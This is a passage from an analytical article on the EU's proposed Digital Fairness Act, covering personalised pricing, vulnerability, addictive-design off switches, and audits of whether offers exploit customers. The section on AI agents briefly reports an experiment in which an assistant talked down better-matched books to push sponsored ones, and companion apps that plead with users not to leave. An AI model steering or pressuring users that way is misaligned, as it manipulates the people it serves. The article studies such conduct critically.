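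Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would oblige a trader to process more personal data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that the bans are narrower than the headlines suggest.

It is sensible not to require shops to identify every vulnerable customer, because they would need to collect far more information about all their customers. But the threshold also suits companies that would rather not know who is vulnerable. Software can detect that a customer responds to free bets after a run of losses without labelling anybody as vulnerable. The company could then exploit that weakness without having the kind of knowledge that triggers the ban on personalised prices.

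In the impact assessment accompanying its proposal, the Commission preferred an option that included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this ban out. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, had asked for a ban on any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. It also complained that companies sort people into categories such as "fragile senior".

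The omission matters most in cases like the late-night free bet. The customer is an adult, and a record of recent losses isn't obviously health data, so Article 12 might not apply. The offer could still be unlawful under the general rules on unfair or aggressive selling, but a regulator would have to prove it case by case, which the list of dark patterns is meant to make unnecessary.

Most personalised prices would stay legal, because most customers are neither minors nor recognisably vulnerable. BEUC wanted to allow prices based on tracking or profiling only if they were reductions. A seller could get round that rule by setting a high list price and giving almost everybody a personal discount. ZipRecruiter, which tested personal prices capped at $499, could have called $499 the standard price and every lower quote a reduction. Dubé and Misra's simulations suggested that limits on the data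 a seller may use can also backfire, but their buyers were businesses, which Article 13 wouldn't cover.

### Who would count as vulnerable?

The 2005 directive gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as because they belong to a category. That fits the evidence from gamblers, who found the same messages attractive at one time and harmful at another.

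The new wording is wider than the old list, but it covers only grave circumstances. A recent bereavement would surely qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness and financial pressure also change how people respond to selling, and these are often too ordinary to sound grave. A customer who is tired and £80 down might or might not qualify. The phrase about gravity comes from the existing rules on aggressive selling, where it describes something a trader exploits, so it was not written to identify everybody who needs protection.

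There is a case for requiring some level of severity, because a shop could hardly advertise in the evening if the law treated every tired shopper as vulnerable. It might work better to set a lower threshold when a company has selected people because of their condition. Software that waits until a customer is exhausted relies on that exhaustion, whereas an evening advert shown to everyone reaches some exhausted people by accident.

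### An off switch for addictive features

Consumer law has traditionally dealt with decisions to buy, so it doesn't apply easily to free video apps. Article 3(3) of the proposal would make clear that continuing to use a service also counts as a "transactional decision". A feed that impairs someone's decision to stop could then be an unfair practice even if they spend no money.

According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on child safety online, are also the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. ITIF objects that the category has no clinical basis, but a regulator could assess compulsive or excessive use without diagnosing anyone.

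Article 17 would require services to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that the company could reasonably foresee having that effect. These include autoplay, infinite scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and certain interactions with AI. Adults could separately disable paid loot boxes, which are bundles of game items whose contents players see only after paying. Sellers would have to disclose the odds, and minors could not buy the boxes.

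Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves too much to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its public consultation, 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to these features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so it is weak evidence of what users in general would prefer.

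Evidence on how people use such controls supports her more strongly. Users of the YouTube Shorts extension rarely adjusted its settings unless it prompted them, whereas most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set and kept phone limits after surveys guided them through it. An off switch would probably achieve little if it were hidden in a menu, but it might achieve a good deal if the app offered it at the right moment.

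Turning features off by default would help people who never open their settings, and anyone who likes automatic play could turn it back on. It would also give companies a reason to keep asking people to turn features on. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the off switch will tire people, as cookie banners made them tired of privacy controls. But those banners appear because companies need consent before they track people, so the same concern applies at least as much to an opt-in rule. The ban on repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision would help under either rule, if regulators enforced it.

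She also asks whether a company could defend a manipulative feature by pointing to the switch. Article 17 overlaps with the general bans on manipulative interfaces and unfair practices, and she wants the text to make clear that the switch is no defence. This seems right, since a company shouldn't be able to escape a ban on manipulation by letting users opt out of being manipulated. A switch would also do little for the students who stay on TikTok because their friends are there.

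### AI agents

The proposal also has rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony and colleagues say the question of whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they deal with such agents still needs to be considered. Some of its other provisions could apply to assistants too. A companion app that pleads with users to stay every time they say goodbye resembles the banned practice of repeatedly pressing people to change their minds. Article 3(3) would treat the user's choice to keep talking as a decision the law protects.

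Steering is harder to catch with rules about interfaces, because an assistant can leave out the best product and still present its recommendation clearly. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants AI agents to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put a client's interests first.

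Such a duty would forbid what happened in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, where an assistant talked down books that better matched the reader in favour of sponsored ones, and labels did little to prevent it. The difficulty is deciding whom an assistant works for. A buyer's own shopping agent could reasonably owe the buyer loyalty, but a shop's assistant works for the shop, as a salesperson does, and customers may not notice the difference when both are called assistants.

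### How much would consumers gain?

Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, estimates its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, or roughly €30 for each of the EU's about 450 million people. The total includes the value of lost time as well as money.

Counting lost time makes the figure much less certain than a total of unwanted subscription fees would be, because someone has to decide how many hours people lose and what an hour is worth. The number of hours can vary a great deal. For example, Allcott and colleagues' estimate of unwanted use more than doubled when they added the effects of habit to their model, and the value of lost time would more than double too.

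Any such estimate also depends on how many companies would comply and how many people would use the off switch. To judge whether the law was worth having, one would need to subtract from the detriment avoided what companies spend on redesigning their services, some of which customers would pay for through higher prices, and the value of any helpful personalisation that companies withdrew as a precaution.

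## How can anyone test whether an offer helps or exploits?

A regulator who suspects a shop of exploiting people, or a shop that wants to know whether it treats customers well, can measure what an offer changed, whether people were later glad of the change, and whether they were in a weak position when the offer arrived. These measurements can't settle whether the influence was wrongful, because that also depends on how it worked and what the company owed the customer.

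| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a random holdout group no offer | Purchases the offer caused | Whether buyers gained from them | The company |
| Compare returns, cancellations and complaints with the holdout group's | Extra purchases that soon disappointed people | Slow faults, lost time and things nobody can return, such as a lost bet | The company, though regulators see some complaints |
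| Ask both groups about regret months later | Disappointment that never led to a return | People who don't answer or have talked themselves round | Anyone who can contact both groups |
| Tell a random half of recipients why they got the offer | Sales that depend on customers not knowing | Exploitation that works in the open | The company, or researchers with volunteers |
| Compare the offer's effect on people in a weak position with its effect on others | Sales that come from debt, losses or tiredness | Weaknesses nobody recorded | Mostly the company |
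| Make leaving easy and see who stays | Features people tolerate because leaving is a nuisance | Habit, and pressure from friends who stay | The company |

### An audit of one offer

Suppose a shop picks 20,000 customers, sends an offer to a random half of them and sends the rest nothing.

| | Sent the offer | Holdout group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Purchases | 600 | 400 | 200 |
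| Share returned | 15% | 8% | |
| Returns | 90 | 32 | 58 |
| Purchases kept | 510 | 368 | 142 |

The offer caused 200 extra purchases and 58 extra returns, which implies that customers returned 29 per cent of the extra purchases. A shop that looked only at the people it had written to would see a return rate of 15 per cent, because that figure also includes about 400 purchases that would have happened anyway.

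With groups of this size, the margin of error puts the return rate on the extra sales between about 18 and 40 per cent, still well above the holdout group's 8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that customers who would have bought anyway returned 8 per cent of their purchases with or without the offer. But some of them might have rushed to use the offer and chosen the wrong size. If their return rate rose to 12 per cent, they would account for 48 of the 90 returns, and the rate on the extra sales would be 21 per cent.

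The audit suggests that the offer led people to buy things that suited them less well. It doesn't prove manipulation, because people who buy only when prompted are likely to be less sure of their choice than people who were already looking for the product. A shop that truthfully tells customers they can try a coat at home and return it free will attract hesitant buyers and get many coats back without tricking anyone. A low return rate wouldn't rule out manipulation either, because a product's superficial appeal can last beyond the returns period.

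To find out what caused the returns, the shop could test the same discount with and without a countdown clock. If the clock brought in more sales and customers returned far more of those purchases, the pressure of the clock would be the likely cause.

The shop also needs to check the 142 extra purchases that people kept. Suppose that three months later it asks everyone who kept the item whether they regret buying it. In the offer group 102 people (20 per cent) say yes, compared with 37 (10 per cent) in the holdout group. The 200 extra purchases then divide into 58 returned, 65 kept and regretted, and 77 kept without regret. The shop should also ask people in the holdout group who bought nothing whether they would have liked to hear about the item, because not hearing about it can also leave customers worse off.

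These questions should be about the purchase rather than life in general. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop of 18 people, mostly from large platforms. Participants agreed that changes to a feed typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of unfavourable comparison with others fell by 2 per cent, but general well-being didn't measurably change. An audit that asked only whether customers were happy would probably find no effect, even if the offer had done some harm.

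### Does the offer survive an explanation?

The shop could send a third group of 10,000 the same offer with a true explanation of why they got it, such as "You usually buy when we write to you late at night." If purchases fell from 600 to 450, three-quarters of the extra sales would seem to depend on customers not knowing the reason. That would count heavily against the offer on the hidden-influence account. But some customers might have refused a good offer because the explanation unsettled them.

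If purchases stayed at 600, customers might have accepted the reason, or they might not have read it. More than half the people who received a warning in the sponsored-book experiment chose a sponsored book anyway. An explanation can also promote the item. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform at the workshop increased engagement by telling users which other people had clicked on an item. So an auditor has to check that the explanation gives the company's actual reason for sending the offer.

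A betting company's offer could pass this test and still exploit people who are losing. To detect that, an auditor would compare the uplift among customers who had just lost money with the uplift among the rest. Such comparisons need large trials. If a tenth of the customers in the shop's audit were behind with their bills, there would be about 1,000 of them in each group. An offer that worked equally well on them and on everyone else would cause 20 extra purchases among them, with a margin of error of 19.

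The effort is worthwhile because a 1 per cent average change may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They cite work at YouTube that tried to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5 per cent of users, rather than by the average user. A company could judge its offers the same way, by what happens to the customers who do worst.

### Ranking by what people say

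Companies can also use some of these measurements in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already asking users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and training software to predict the answers. The predictions were rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with users' actual answers. The wording of the questions also mattered, because nearly everyone gives a post four or five out of five when the question sets a low standard.

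Most platforms also score posts for quality, for example by marking down clickbait. Facebook stopped using many of these scores in the feeds of a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. A company that cares only about how much people use its platform may therefore have a reason to consider more than predicted clicks, provided it can wait for the results.

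Since then, companies have published larger tests of survey-based ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for identifying videos that matched viewers' interests were right 48.3 per cent of the time, and the new survey-based model was right 63.2 per cent of the time. In a trial on more than 10 million people, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

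The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5 per cent of views, and they answer fewer than 2 per cent of the time, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) kept these answers in a separate part of the company's model so that clicks and viewing time didn't swamp them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and viewing time rose by about half a per cent in both.

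These results show that surveying users can improve a feed without reducing how much people use it. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because both companies judged success partly by the same surveys they had trained the software to predict. The survey questions are also about single videos, and someone can be satisfied with each of 100 clips and still regret the evening. Feed B in the earlier example, which was mildly enjoyable but kept people from something better, would have scored well on such a survey.

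Companies also choose which survey question to ask. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large social media platform. Asking people how likely they were to come back for similar posts raised the accuracy of predictions of whether they returned the next day from 78 to 83 per cent. Asking whether a video had been worth their time didn't improve the predictions. A company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts return visits would therefore drop the one closest to consumer welfare. In a trial, ranking by the question about coming back raised sessions per user by 0.03 per cent in 14 days and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6 per cent. All the researchers work for Meta, and they acknowledge that the trial doesn't establish longer-run value to users.

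### Why do so few people use the controls?

A platform can give people a setting to choose what they want instead of guessing. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. Making a control easier to find can help a lot, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

A setting's default often affects people's choices more than the option to change it does. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document, which came out in a court case, on the setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide them, but when Meta hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Neither figure reliably measures how many people want like counts hidden. A fairer test would be to make everyone choose, with neither option preselected, and ask them again a month later. The few people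 who use controls still provide useful information. When Facebook used clicks on the small "x" that hides a post to predict what others would dislike, the share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent.

Some reformers want to go further and let customers choose the recommender itself, perhaps from another company. That protects customers only if they can tell a good recommender from a bad one. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether people can do this. In the experiment, 284 Americans repeatedly chose one of ten small lotteries from a ranked list. One algorithm ranked the lotteries only by how well they suited the person's attitude to risk. The other also ranked lotteries higher if they cost the "platform" less to provide. Participants tried each algorithm for ten rounds, under the names Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2. They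 chose lotteries worth an average of $0.70 less when they used the platform's version.

Each participant then received $1 to keep or spend on better odds of getting their preferred algorithm for the last ten rounds. They paid an average of $0.14 towards the better algorithm, but the amount had little to do with how much it had helped them. Schleef's earlier draft, from February 2026, reported that willingness to pay rose by only $0.15 for each extra $1 of estimated gain, which seemed to show that people undervalue good recommendations.

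The July 2026 draft no longer makes that claim. Spending the full dollar raised the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50 to 100 per cent, and only one of the ten rounds could count towards a participant's pay. The dollar therefore bought about half of $0.70, or 35 cents. Anyone interested only in money should have spent nothing, however much the algorithm had helped them, so the weak response isn't evidence that participants undervalued it.

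A simpler and more worrying result in the February draft is that 88 of its 298 participants paid to improve their chances of getting the worse algorithm. They had only their own experience to judge by, and a plain description of each algorithm's purpose might have helped. But real products differ in many more ways than these lotteries did, which should make a biased recommender harder to spot.

### Recommenders that ask, or hold back

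Software can adjust recommendations for people who won't change the settings themselves. The YouTube Shorts extension described earlier asked people what they wanted while they watched, then imitated the behaviour of an interested viewer so that YouTube's algorithm would supply more of it. Barua and colleagues found that its users spent 59 per cent of their viewing time on videos they wanted to see, against 21 per cent for people who had to start the adjustment themselves. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use, so the prompts don't seem to have been a burden. The prototype is promising but unproven, since the study had only 15 participants and lasted ten days. The much larger experiment by Khambatta and colleagues also supports asking people what they would ideally like. Ranking by stated preferences can have drawbacks, such as the more one-sided political feed in the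 Twitter audit.

A recommender can also decline to recommend. Under the rule from Uğurel and Yabe described earlier, it suggests an outing only if P(net benefit ≥ 0) is high enough. Under their second rule, it does so only if expected regret ≤ ε, where regret is how much better the person's best alternative would have been, and ε is the most expected regret the designer will tolerate.

Suppose a restaurant across town would be worth 3 to someone after the journey, and the café next door would be worth 5. The restaurant passes the first rule, but its regret is 2 (5 minus 3), so it fails the second if ε is 1. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules only on simulated travellers, partly because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation. A holdout group, which doesn't get the recommendation, can show what people experience without it on average, but not what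 each individual would have experienced.

### What does testing cost, and who can do it?

A holdout group costs a shop the profit on the sales it forgoes. If the shop in the audit earns £6 on each purchase a customer keeps and loses £4 on each return, leaving 10,000 people out costs it 142 × £6 − 58 × £4, or £620. The main drawback of surveys is that they interrupt customers, rather than their expense. Acting on the results can be much more expensive than running the tests, since a company may have to give up its most profitable offers.

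Testing also creates evidence of what a company knew. A company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to run the tests, so regulators may have to require them.

Outsiders can run some tests without the company's help, as Rockloff and colleagues did by asking gamblers to opt out of betting offers. Researchers can also use a browser extension to change what volunteers see online. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a six-month trial of five alternative rankings of social media posts on 9,386 people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which invited entries for the trial, estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per ranking, or $250,000 for five. The trial covered only people using social media on a desktop computer, and a browser extension can't rearrange what a phone app shows.

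Even a well-funded outsider can't see which customers the software passed over, what uplift it predicted or which versions of a message the company tried and dropped. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study the risks they pose to society, but this doesn't cover most shops and betting companies. The company that sends an offer like the late-night free bet owns the records that would show whether the offer went mainly to people who were losing.
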